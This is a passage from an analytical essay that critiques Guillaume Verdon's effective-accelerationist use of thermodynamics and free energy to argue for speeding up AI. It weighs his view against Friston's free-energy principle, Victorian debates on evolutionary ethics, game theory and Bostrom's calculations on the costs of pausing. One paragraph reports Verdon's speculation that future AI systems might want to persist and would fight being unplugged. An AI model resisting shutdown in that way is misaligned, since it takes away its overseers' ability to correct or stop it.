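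Civilizations also change as they persist. Verdon told Hsu that a species that stays the same becomes less fit as its surroundings change, while one that changes quickly loses mutual information with its earlier form, meaning that observing one reveals less about the other. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, suggests that a pattern's "compressed identity" is what persists.

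Either approach requires deciding which features of a civilization count. If machines replaced every human being and kept the power stations running, someone who identifies civilization with its technology would say it had survived, while someone who identifies it with people would say it had ended, even though both would agree on the number of watts.

### Variational free energy

Verdon told Hsu that readers could go through Friston's work and see that persistence is correlated with capturing free energy. Friston is known for the free-energy principle, which began as a theory of the brain. The "free energy" in its name is variational free energy, a quantity from statistics that measures how badly a creature's beliefs fit what it senses:

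F_var = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Here o is an observation and s is a state of the world that might have caused it. The creature currently gives that state a probability of q(s). Its model of the world gives a probability of p(o, s) to the state and the observation occurring together. The sum is over all the possible states. The same quantity can also be written as

F_var = −ln p(o) + D

The first term is the surprise, which is large if the model assigned the observation a low probability. D measures how far the creature's beliefs are from the ones it would reach by applying Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Since D is never negative, variational free energy is never less than the surprise. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) describes variational free energy as a tractable upper bound,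 which a system can use even when the surprise is too hard to calculate.

Imagine a hiker who cannot remember whether she has any food left. She thinks the two possibilities equally likely. A bag with food in it would feel light 10 per cent of the time and an empty bag 90 per cent of the time. She picks up the bag and it feels light. Her variational free energy now depends on what she believes:

| Probability she gives to having no food | Variational free energy |
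|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The lowest value, 0.69, equals the surprise, and she reaches it at 90 per cent, the answer Bayes's rule gives. Certainty gives a higher value, because a bag with food in it sometimes feels light.

The hiker lowers her variational free energy by 0.51 when she accepts that she has probably run out of food. She captures no energy by doing so, and her brain uses about 20 joules for every second she spends thinking about it. If the bag had felt heavy, she would have concluded that she probably had food for dinner, and her variational free energy would have fallen by the same amount.

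*A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) also distinguishes variational from thermodynamic free energy. Lowering variational free energy moves a creature towards states that are likely under its model, whereas lowering thermodynamic free energy moves a system towards equilibrium, and a hiker at equilibrium would be dead. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes Friston's variational free energy as a trade-off between a belief's accuracy and its complexity, and calls a derivation without the free-energy analogy more transparent.

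### Eating as a way to avoid surprise

Creatures can also avoid surprise by changing the world instead of their beliefs. In Friston's theory, an animal's model includes the expectation that it will be fed, so hunger is surprising and the animal looks for food. This gives Verdon a practical link between the two kinds of free energy, because an animal that predicts its surroundings accurately will usually find enough food.

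The link depends on the expectations built into the model. Critics of Friston have long asked why an animal that minimizes surprise does not find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston answers that animals do not expect to live in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. By the same reasoning, a village that has always been poor and expects to remain so is seldom surprised by poverty. It could keep its variational free energy low for centuries while capturing very little thermodynamic free energy.

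Verdon uses the theory to argue both for and against caution. He told Hsu that systems become more intelligent to avoid surprises that would destroy them, but he also criticized people who fear AI for wanting to reduce their uncertainty about the future. Friston's theory is compatible with both attitudes. A creature chooses its next action by comparing the expected free energy of each option, which is lower if the action is likely to bring about outcomes the creature prefers or to teach it something. The hiker might detour to a mountain hut because there could be food inside, or just to find out whether there is. How much danger she should accept on the way depends on her preferences, which are inputs to the mathematics.

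### Where the two free energies meet

In matter at equilibrium, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so it falls exponentially as energy rises. In *entropic motivation and the roots of agency*, Kiefer uses this relation to argue that thermodynamic and variational free energies are closely connected.

Suppose an engineer builds a microscopic switch with two positions, "food" and "empty", and sets the energy of each to −kT ln p(o, s). For the hiker's light bag this comes to 3.0 kT for "food" and 0.8 kT for "empty". Whatever the probabilities of finding the switch in each position, it is then true that

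U − TS = kT × F_var

so the two free energies are one quantity in different units. If the switch starts out equally likely to be in either position and then settles, it will be at "empty" 90 per cent of the time. It has arrived at the hiker's answer without calculating anything.

This is the best case for treating variational and thermodynamic free energy together, and it has a practical use in Extropic's chips. But it does not support Verdon's argument about capturing energy, because a device for which the two quantities coincide lowers its variational free energy by using up thermodynamic free energy. The switch loses 0.51 kT of thermodynamic free energy, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, in reaching its answer.

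A second link concerns memory. In 2012 Susanne Still, Gavin Crooks and two colleagues found that a system responding to changing surroundings must waste at least kT ln 2 of free energy for every bit it remembers that does not help predict what comes next. In principle, then, a system can waste less energy by remembering only what helps it predict. But the minimum waste for a billion useless bits is only 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, while a phone battery stores about 50,000 joules. Real brains and computers lose nearly all their energy for other reasons.

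### Can Friston's principle rank civilizations?

In a talk quoted in *The Physics of Survival*, Ramstead calls the free-energy principle a kind of generalization of the second law to open systems. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* treats it as a physical necessity for anything that persists as a distinguishable thing. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* makes the more careful claim that one can model a lasting system as if it minimized variational free energy. In her 2025 book, the philosopher Kathryn Nave rejects the framework as an account of living organisms, according to New Books Network's *A Drive to Survive*.

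Even if the strongest of these claims were true, it would do little to support Verdon's argument. If everything that persists must minimize variational free energy, then a monastery that has lasted a thousand years does so just as an industrial empire does. Because every surviving society meets this condition, it cannot show which of them has made more progress.

Verdon told Hsu that, as part of his plan to set out his ideas in peer-reviewed papers, he had teamed up with people from Friston's school and that they would have work coming out. A related physics paper from that school, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2024; revised December 2025), applies generative models to systems away from equilibrium. Verdon is not an author, and the paper is about how to model matter, not about what is good.

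### Three civilizations compared

Verdon treats persistence and free-energy capture as two aspects of one standard. They can give opposite rankings. Imagine three civilizations, called Flare, Ember and Hearth, each of which uses power at a constant rate until it ends:

| | Power | Kardashev rating | Duration | Total energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 10²⁶ W | 2.0 | 1,000 years | 3.2 × 10³⁶ J |
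| Ember | 10¹³ W | 0.7 | 10 billion years | 3.2 × 10³⁰ J |
| Hearth | 10²¹ W | 1.5 | 1 billion years | 3.2 × 10³⁷ J |

Flare captures a quarter of the Sun's output but lasts only about a thousand years. Ember uses about half as much power as people do today and outlasts the Sun. Flare's peak power is ten trillion times Ember's, and it uses a million times as much energy in total, but Ember lasts ten million times as long. Ember would have to last 10¹⁶ years to use as much energy as Flare.

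With Hearth included, each measure has a different winner:

- peak power: Flare, Hearth, Ember
- total energy: Hearth, Flare, Ember
- duration: Ember, Hearth, Flare

Verdon has supported all three rankings. The Kardashev scale favours Flare, the coherence time of civilization favours Ember, and his remark about conserving free energy to secure more of it favours Hearth. Using total energy, which is power multiplied by time, as a compromise means accepting that doubling a civilization's power makes up for halving its lifespan, and no law of physics sets that rate of exchange.

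Total energy may also fail to distinguish between the candidates. The accelerating expansion of the universe probably limits how much free energy any civilization can ever reach. Two civilizations that eventually use up the same supply have the same total, even if one takes a million times as long.

Verdon could answer that power and duration usually rise together. He told Hsu that a civilization that keeps advancing will be able to protect itself from asteroids, while a stagnant one may be wiped out. This is a good argument for growth until a civilization can deflect asteroids, but a weaker one after that. Growth also brings dangers, such as more powerful weapons.

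Others start from similar physics but give nearly the opposite advice. *Frankly 117 Transcript Behavioral Thermodynamics Part 1* (2025), from The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and the environment, states that systems will organize themselves to use whatever energy is available, and Verdon would agree. But the transcript also expresses the hope that a self-aware species can learn to put its future security ahead of short-term gains, and to prefer "enduring power over maximum power". That preference would favor Ember over Flare in the table.

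### Following the gradient

In mathematics, a gradient gives the direction of steepest increase from the current point, but no information about what lies further on. The world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly 4 × 10²² joules. Burning them all in one year would raise humanity's Kardashev rating from 0.73 to about 0.91, but the following year the rating would fall far below today's. Verdon would reject this plan, since he wants to conserve free energy for the long run. That requires looking ahead, so he cannot rely on the gradient alone.

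Energy use can also rise without benefiting anyone. If everyone in the world ran a 2,300-watt electric heater day and night in an empty field, world energy use would double and the Kardashev rating would rise by 0.03, to 0.76. Nobody would be warmer, wiser or more likely to survive. Milder waste commonly occurs, as in badly controlled office buildings where the heating and air conditioning run at the same time and counteract each other.

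Verdon's description of the Kardashev scale would exclude such cases. He told Hsu that it measures the free energy that people capture and use for the "sustenance and growth" of civilization, but the formula has no such condition. To apply the condition, someone would have to decide which of the world's energy uses sustain civilization, and people would disagree about cruise ships, cathedrals and advertising.

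Benefits can also rise while energy use falls. Anders Sandberg, the former Extropian, told Clearer Thinking that most of what civilization does could run far more efficiently, and that computers use far more energy than the physical minimum for their work. LED lamps give as much light as incandescent bulbs for about a sixth of the power. Such an invention moves civilization down the Kardashev scale, unless people use the saved energy for more light or something else.

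Late in the interview, Verdon introduced another standard that deals with this problem. He called a civilization's total intelligence "the ultimate good" and said that it equals the power the civilization uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt. By this standard, better chips count as progress even if energy use stays the same. Making computers 10,000 times more efficient would increase machine intelligence 10,000-fold without changing the Kardashev rating. Supplying the old computers with 10,000 times as much power would produce the same intelligence, and would raise the rating by 0.4 if all energy use grew in proportion. Someone who cares about intelligence should be indifferent between the two, apart from the cost of the electricity, while someone who follows the Kardashev gradient should choose the second.

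Physics has no unit of intelligence, so nobody can measure intelligence per watt as directly as miles per gallon. Researchers can, however, measure how much energy a particular computing task takes.

### Extropic's energy per sample

Verdon's company, Extropic, has made a claim of this kind. Its chips are meant to draw random samples, which many AI systems need. An ordinary processor produces these with long sequences of exact operations. On Extropic's design, each bit flips at random, and its neighbours influence the odds:

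P(bit = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is a weighted sum of the neighbouring bits. After many flips, the pattern of bits is a sample from the distribution that the weights define, much as the microscopic switch settled on "empty" 90 per cent of the time.

In October 2025 Andraž Jelinčič, Verdon and three colleagues published *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. They estimated that a machine with this architecture could generate small pictures of clothing as well as a graphics processor does, with about 10,000 times less energy per picture. They had built and measured the circuit that produces the random bits, but not the whole machine, so they simulated its sampling on ordinary processors and calculated its energy use from a model of the circuits.

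Anyone with a finished chip could test this claim by generating pictures of equal quality on both machines and comparing the energy used. The chip might use 10,000 times less energy, 10 times less, or no less at all. daily.dev's summary of the 2025 conversation gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times for thermodynamic computing in general. In the 2026 interview, Verdon spoke of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt", which goes well beyond the paper, because drawing a low-resolution shoe is much simpler than the tasks people now give to large AI models.

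## Whether the physics supports speeding up AI

Even if the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) were right that matter tends towards civilizations that capture more free energy, they would still need a premise linking that tendency to what people ought to do about AI. Victorian writers looked for such a premise in evolution, and their dispute raised many of the same issues.

### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

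The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought evolution led toward good outcomes. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that conduct becomes more evolved as it makes life longer and fuller, and that what people call good conduct is the most evolved kind. He had earlier opposed public relief for the poor, partly because he thought it kept alive people whom nature would have weeded out.

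Spencer held that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain. He expected evolution to bring this about, because animals that enjoy what harms them die out. Verdon's claim that pain is a creature's estimate of whether it will last is close to this. But Verdon keeps the evolutionary process and drops happiness, the goal Spencer expected it to reach.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had defended Darwin for more than thirty years, so his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in May 1893, *Evolution and Ethics*, surprised people. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought its conclusion sounded something like a retraction. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution might explain how people came to have both tendencies, but it gave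 them no new reason to prefer one.

Huxley also distrusted the word "fittest", because it suggests "best". Which creatures are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold again, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle for existence, and that it should try to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

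Spencer objected in a published letter that Huxley was setting human beings apart from nature, although their morality is also a product of evolution. Huxley agreed that morality had evolved, and in 1894 he added an introduction that compared society to a garden. The gardener is as natural as the weeds, but the garden lasts only as long as the gardener keeps pulling them out. A treaty that halted AI development would likewise be as much a product of physics as a data centre is, so advice to go along with nature favours neither.

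The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticized Spencer for using "more evolved" and "better" interchangeably, and offered a test for any definition of good. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved society is a good one would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both terms can disagree about the answer, so the terms cannot mean the same thing.

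Verdon told Hsu in 2026 that e/acc still aims to maximize what is good and only refines the definition, by basing it on physics instead of human feeling. But people can sensibly ask whether an empire that doubled its coal output with forced labour had become better, which they couldn't do if "good" meant "captures more free energy".

A well-known weakness of Moore's test is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Goodness might likewise be free-energy capture. But chemists accept that water is H₂O because this explains why water boils, freezes and splits into two gases as it does. A theory of goodness would likewise have to explain the judgements people are surest of, such as that torture is wrong, and the amount of free energy captured explains very few of them.

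### Taking the universe's side

The founders ask people to follow the "will of the universe". The best case for doing so is that this process produced good things before anyone existed to direct it, turning hot gas into stars and chemistry into creatures that write music. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had been afraid of new branches on its family tree. On this view, anyone glad to exist should not try to stop the next branch.

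That record leaves out the failures, including the extinction of more than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived. Owing our existence to a process also does not oblige us to continue it, just as people whose grandparents met because of a war are not obliged to support another one.

A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. His chemistry is correct, but nobody would want him as their doctor. A follower of e/acc could reply that the doctor has picked the wrong tendency, since healthy people capture more energy than corpses do. But the follower would also be picking one tendency out of many, and nothing in physics identifies any of them as the will of the universe.

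Verdon gave a subtler defence when Hsu asked him about people who would not accept the disappearance of human beings in exchange for anything. He answered that natural selection has given every creature a bias towards its own genes and ideas, and that people should instead take an average view of all lifelike matter. He likened critics who find this inhuman to people yelling at Galileo.

But selection also shaped curiosity, ambition and the urge to spread. If an evolutionary origin discredits a preference, it also discredits the taste for expansion. Galileo corrected a mistake about where the Earth is, but his discovery did not establish what people should care about. People who try to be less human-centred often come to care about more of the creatures that can suffer. Verdon dismisses one such concern, for farmed shrimp, as a distraction.

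### If nothing can stop it

Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (August 1893), feared that if society fought the cosmos, as Huxley wanted, society might lose. Verdon is more certain. He told Hsu that people do not have the power to stop progress, and he told one of Hsu's colleagues that if the United States and China agreed to pause AI, they would continue developing it in secret.

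The principle behind this is sound. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and people who work for a hopeless cause have less time for other causes. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, people would do better to prepare for its dangers than to campaign against it.

This also works against e/acc, as Verdon's comparison of thermodynamics with gravity did. Growth needs no advocates if it is inevitable, and if people can stop it, then stopping it is consistent with physics. Verdon's account of his own work supports the second possibility. He told Hsu's colleagues that the world is far easier to steer than people think, that he wanted to prevent the over-regulation of AI, and that his side had won, at least for now. He believes the outcomes would have been pretty bad if nobody had done this.

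People have given up technologies that worked. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since. Under a 1987 treaty, governments phased out CFCs, gases that were destroying the ozone layer. AI may be harder to stop because it is more useful than either and harder to supervise, but that is a judgement about AI and governments rather than a conclusion from physics.

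Verdon's reply to the dilemma, as he told Hsu, is that people cannot change where things are going but can decide not to cause unnecessary suffering on the way. This is coherent, because reducing suffering can be worthwhile even when the outcome is fixed, as it is in hospice care.

But the reply assumes that suffering matters, and Verdon said in the same interview that suffering is not even objective from the standpoint of physics. The reply also removes much of the reason to hurry. If civilization is bound to climb the Kardashev scale eventually, a pause can only postpone the climb. Someone who wants less suffering along the way could wait for safer methods, unless waiting caused more suffering than it prevented.

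### Accelerate or die

Verdon's slogan is that people must "accelerate or die", because rivals will outcompete whoever does not grow. This is the most persuasive of e/acc's premises because it does not require anyone to value growth for its own sake. A country that cares mainly about poetry or religion still needs enough power to protect them. Hsu imagined a world in which one half slows AI down and the other does not, and he and Verdon both expected the faster half to win.

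Whether this justifies a race depends on what the two halves can agree. Suppose each half scores the possible outcomes for itself like this:

| | The other half pauses | The other half races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 8 | 2 |
| **We race** | 10 | 4 |

Each half scores two points more by racing than by pausing, whatever the other half does. Both therefore race and score 4, though they would both prefer to pause and score 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If an agreement takes 3 points from any half that races, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other half does. If inspectors would catch only three in ten secret programmes, a penalty of 10 points for each one caught has the same average effect.

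Verdon may be right to expect cheating, depending on how well inspectors can track chips and electricity. Physics helps them somewhat, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts must release all that power as heat, which is hard to hide.

The slogan also assumes that those who accelerate will be among the winners. Verdon told Hsu that accelerationists are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while people who retreat to bunkers select themselves out of the gene pool. Hsu remarked that people can always join the Amish, who do very well by this standard. The Amish adopt new technology slowly and selectively, and they grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024. That growth was possible partly because they live in rich countries with modern armies.

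If machines eventually outcompete people, people may gain nothing from having helped the machines. They could be like the horses that cars replaced, which could not profit from the change as a coachman who invested in cars could.

### Persistence as everyone's goal already

Verdon's recent statements suggest a way around the gap between "is" and "ought". If every agent already aims to persist, nobody has to argue for that aim. Advice on how to persist would then apply to everyone, just as dietary advice applies to everyone who wants to be healthy.

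The claim is hard to maintain, even in the interview where Verdon makes it. When asked to describe a future in which a world government controls everyone with a single powerful AI, he told Hsu that he would "rather die than let that outcome happen". He also said that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own persistence, although he says elsewhere that every system tries to maximize its persistence.

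He could answer that a person who dies for freedom helps the idea of freedom persist. But nearly everything people do helps some idea persist, including campaigning to pause AI. If all of it counts, the premise no longer gives a reason to choose one action over another.

Even if every agent aimed at its own persistence, it would not follow that each aims at the persistence of civilization. If two shipwrecked sailors cling to a plank that can hold only one, both want to survive, but each needs the other to let go. Verdon thinks that future AI systems might come to want to persist, and that threatening to unplug them would then provoke a war. He concludes that people should not threaten the machines, though someone could also take his prediction as a reason not to build machines that want to persist.

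### What a ten-year pause would cost

Now grant e/acc its values as well, and suppose that all that matters is the total free energy civilization ever captures. (Peak power and duration can give different answers, but total energy is the measure that makes every lost year a cost.)

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an idea that would suit e/acc, that stars are turning the universe's negentropy into entropy while nobody uses it. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. Each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the stars could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Delaying their settlement by a century would therefore forgo about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If each star instead supported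 ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

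In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimated that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. A ship leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light years away. A ship leaving a year later would get one light year less far. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction lost is 3 / (16 × 10⁹), or one part in 5.3 billion. Unused starlight adds little to this loss, since our galaxy burns only about one part in 100 billion of its nuclear fuel each year.

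Let p be the chance that civilization survives without a pause, Δp the amount by which a pause raises that chance, and L the fraction of the total energy that the pause loses. The pause breaks even when

(p + Δp)(1 − L) = p

which makes Δp almost exactly p × L. By Ord's estimate, a ten-year pause loses L = 10 / (5 × 10⁹), or 2 × 10⁻⁹. So even if p is close to 1, the pause pays for itself once it cuts the risk of extinction by two in a billion. An asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting in any given decade is about 50 times as large as that.

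Whether the physics supports speeding up AI depends on what limits the future. Overcoming Bias' *What Is At Stake?* argues that our descendants have about a billion years, within a factor of ten, before they meet expanding aliens. If they spread out at a steady speed until then, their power grows with the cube of time and the total energy they capture grows with the fourth power. A ten-year delay would then reduce that total by a fraction of about 4 × 10 / 10⁹, or 4 parts in 100 million.

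| What limits the future | Cut in extinction risk that repays ten years |
|---|---|
| The expansion of the universe | 2 in a billion |
| Aliens, in a billion years | 40 in a billion |
| Aliens, in 100 million years | 400 in a billion |
| Civilization lasts 10,000 years at constant power | 1 in 1,000 |
| Civilization lasts 1,000 years at constant power | 1 in 100 |

Speed begins to matter only if civilization will be short-lived anyway, which is hardly what e/acc expects.

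In this calculation, extinction means the end of both people and machines. If AI systems killed everyone and spread through the galaxies, they might capture just as much energy, and someone who valued only energy would have nothing to regret. Most people would take this as a reason to value something else. But even someone who values only energy should worry about disasters that leave neither people nor machines to capture it, such as a war over AI or a plague that someone designs with AI's help.

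By the same arithmetic, a pause would be a mistake if it raised the risk by two in a billion, perhaps because people then lacked an AI system they needed to stop such a plague. For anyone who wants the most energy in the long run, the pace of development matters almost entirely because it affects the chance of survival.

Hsu suggested that cautious people would accept plenty of variance as long as the worst outcomes stayed very unlikely. Verdon replied that suppressing variance removes the best outcomes along with the worst. He pointed to San Francisco, where many start-ups take risks and a few earn enormous returns, and to investors, whose money grows only if they put it in the market.

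A failed start-up loses only what its backers put in, and other start-ups survive. Civilization cannot spread its risk this way while everyone lives on one planet. Suppose an investor stakes everything she has each year on a bet with a 95 per cent chance of raising her wealth by half and a 5 per cent chance of wiping it out. After 50 years, her average wealth is about 50 million times what she started with, but she has less than an 8 per cent chance of having anything left. A civilization with a finite supply of energy has even less reason to take such bets, because it can reach nearly the same total by growing more slowly.

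### The case for speed from people alive now

In 2003 Bostrom allowed one exception for anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist. They should give more weight to speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper about AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2026) developed this into a detailed case for moving fairly fast. His argument does not rely on thermodynamics.

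About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

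which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When he adds the option of waiting for safer systems, the best delay is usually somewhere between nothing and a few years. He thinks a short pause is most valuable after the systems exist but before anyone fully deploys them, because researchers can then test the real thing.

One simplification in Bostrom's model favours haste. It gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would kill 22 per cent of the people now alive within ten years. About 62 million people actually die each year, out of just over 8 billion, so the true figure is between 7 and 8 per cent. Suppose that launching now carries a 20 per cent risk and that every year of life counts equally. Existing people would then lose more than they gain from a ten-year pause at Bostrom's death rate, even if the pause removed the risk completely. At the actual death rate,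 cutting the risk to about 14 per cent would be enough to offset their losses.

That cut of six percentage points is tens of millions of times larger than the two in a billion that someone who cares about total energy needs. Both calculations use the same physics, and the results differ because of whose future counts.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected that Bostrom had ignored future generations, whom many living people care about, and had said nothing about consent. Haggstrom had insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply a policy and that he has left future generations for later work. Haggstrom sees that postponement as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusions.

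The point about consent is harder to answer. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone. Still, consent does not clearly favour waiting, because people who are dying now have not agreed to a delay that might deprive them of a cure.

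Verdon could use Bostrom's argument, but it depends on the value of longer lives to the people who live them. Verdon told Hsu that if immortality were best for evolution, people would already be immortal.

### Stagnation and concentrated power

Verdon's main objection to a pause is political. He and Hsu argue that only a world government could stop everyone from building advanced AI, because any country left out would win. Such a government would have to watch every computer and ban whole branches of knowledge. It would attract people who want power, and whoever took it over could use its AI to manipulate everyone else. Verdon also expects such a society to stagnate.

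Bostrom's 2026 paper lists similar dangers. A pause could create a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, move AI research into secret or military programmes, or cause a recession in which people fight over what is left. It could also become permanent.

There are precedents for that. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than fifty years. Other pauses have ended sooner. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, but within about two years most were going ahead under safety rules, which governments later relaxed.

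The history of nuclear weapons suggests that controlling a technology does not always require a world government. Under a 1968 treaty, international inspectors check civilian nuclear sites in most countries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Verdon rejects comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because the weapons are useful only for destruction. A better objection is that uranium is much easier to trace than software.

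Speed can concentrate power as well. Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest. If capability doubles every T months, a developer with a lead of m months is ahead by a factor of

2^(m/T)

A six-month lead means having 1.4 times the capability of a rival if capability doubles every year, and 2.8 times if it doubles every four months. A pause that applied only to the leader would narrow the gap, while one that exempted a government's own projects would widen it. Verdon's remedies include open-source AI and a right to own computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms. These would spread AI more widely, and people could adopt them at any pace of AI development.

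He also argues that people who dwell on disasters help cause them, as when researchers who study dangerous viruses let one escape. This can happen when people build the thing they fear, but aircraft engineers spend their careers thinking about crashes, and flying has become far safer.

Verdon is less opposed to central control than he used to be. In the 2026 interview, he said that some balance is important and that a central authority should make a few broad decisions, as the Federal Reserve does with interest rates. But he thinks no regulation of AI is best for now.

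He may be right that a pause would do more harm than good. He could argue this without the physics of free energy, but he would need evidence about how governments use emergency powers, whether inspectors can find hidden data centres and how quickly rivals copy one another's systems.

### The charge of disguised interests

Some critics think the physics is decorative. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, argues that e/acc and effective altruism both put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual pursuit of wealth. In her view, e/acc borrows terms from thermodynamics to win over technologists, who find ideas more credible when they sound scientific. She asks which billionaires have adopted either philosophy and then concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. She also thinks predictions of paradise or doom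 distract people from the harm AI does today, including to hidden workers and artists.

Some of e/acc's supporters have a lot to gain. The investor Marc Andreessen makes money when technology companies grow. Verdon is developing AI chips, and when he predicted to Hsu's colleagues that computers of this kind would drive the next boom, he admitted he was biased. He also said he had taken the position furthest from the prevailing one in order to shift opinion.

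But someone who stands to gain from an argument can still be right. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, such as how well an unfinished chip will work, but not when every step of an argument is public and anyone can check it. White's criticism may explain why investors took to e/acc so readily, but they could have taken just as readily to a sound argument that suited them.

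Verdon uses the same tactic against his opponents. He links warnings about AI to large companies' attempts to get rules that shut out competitors, and jokes that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder. Some of them may have one, but that doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.
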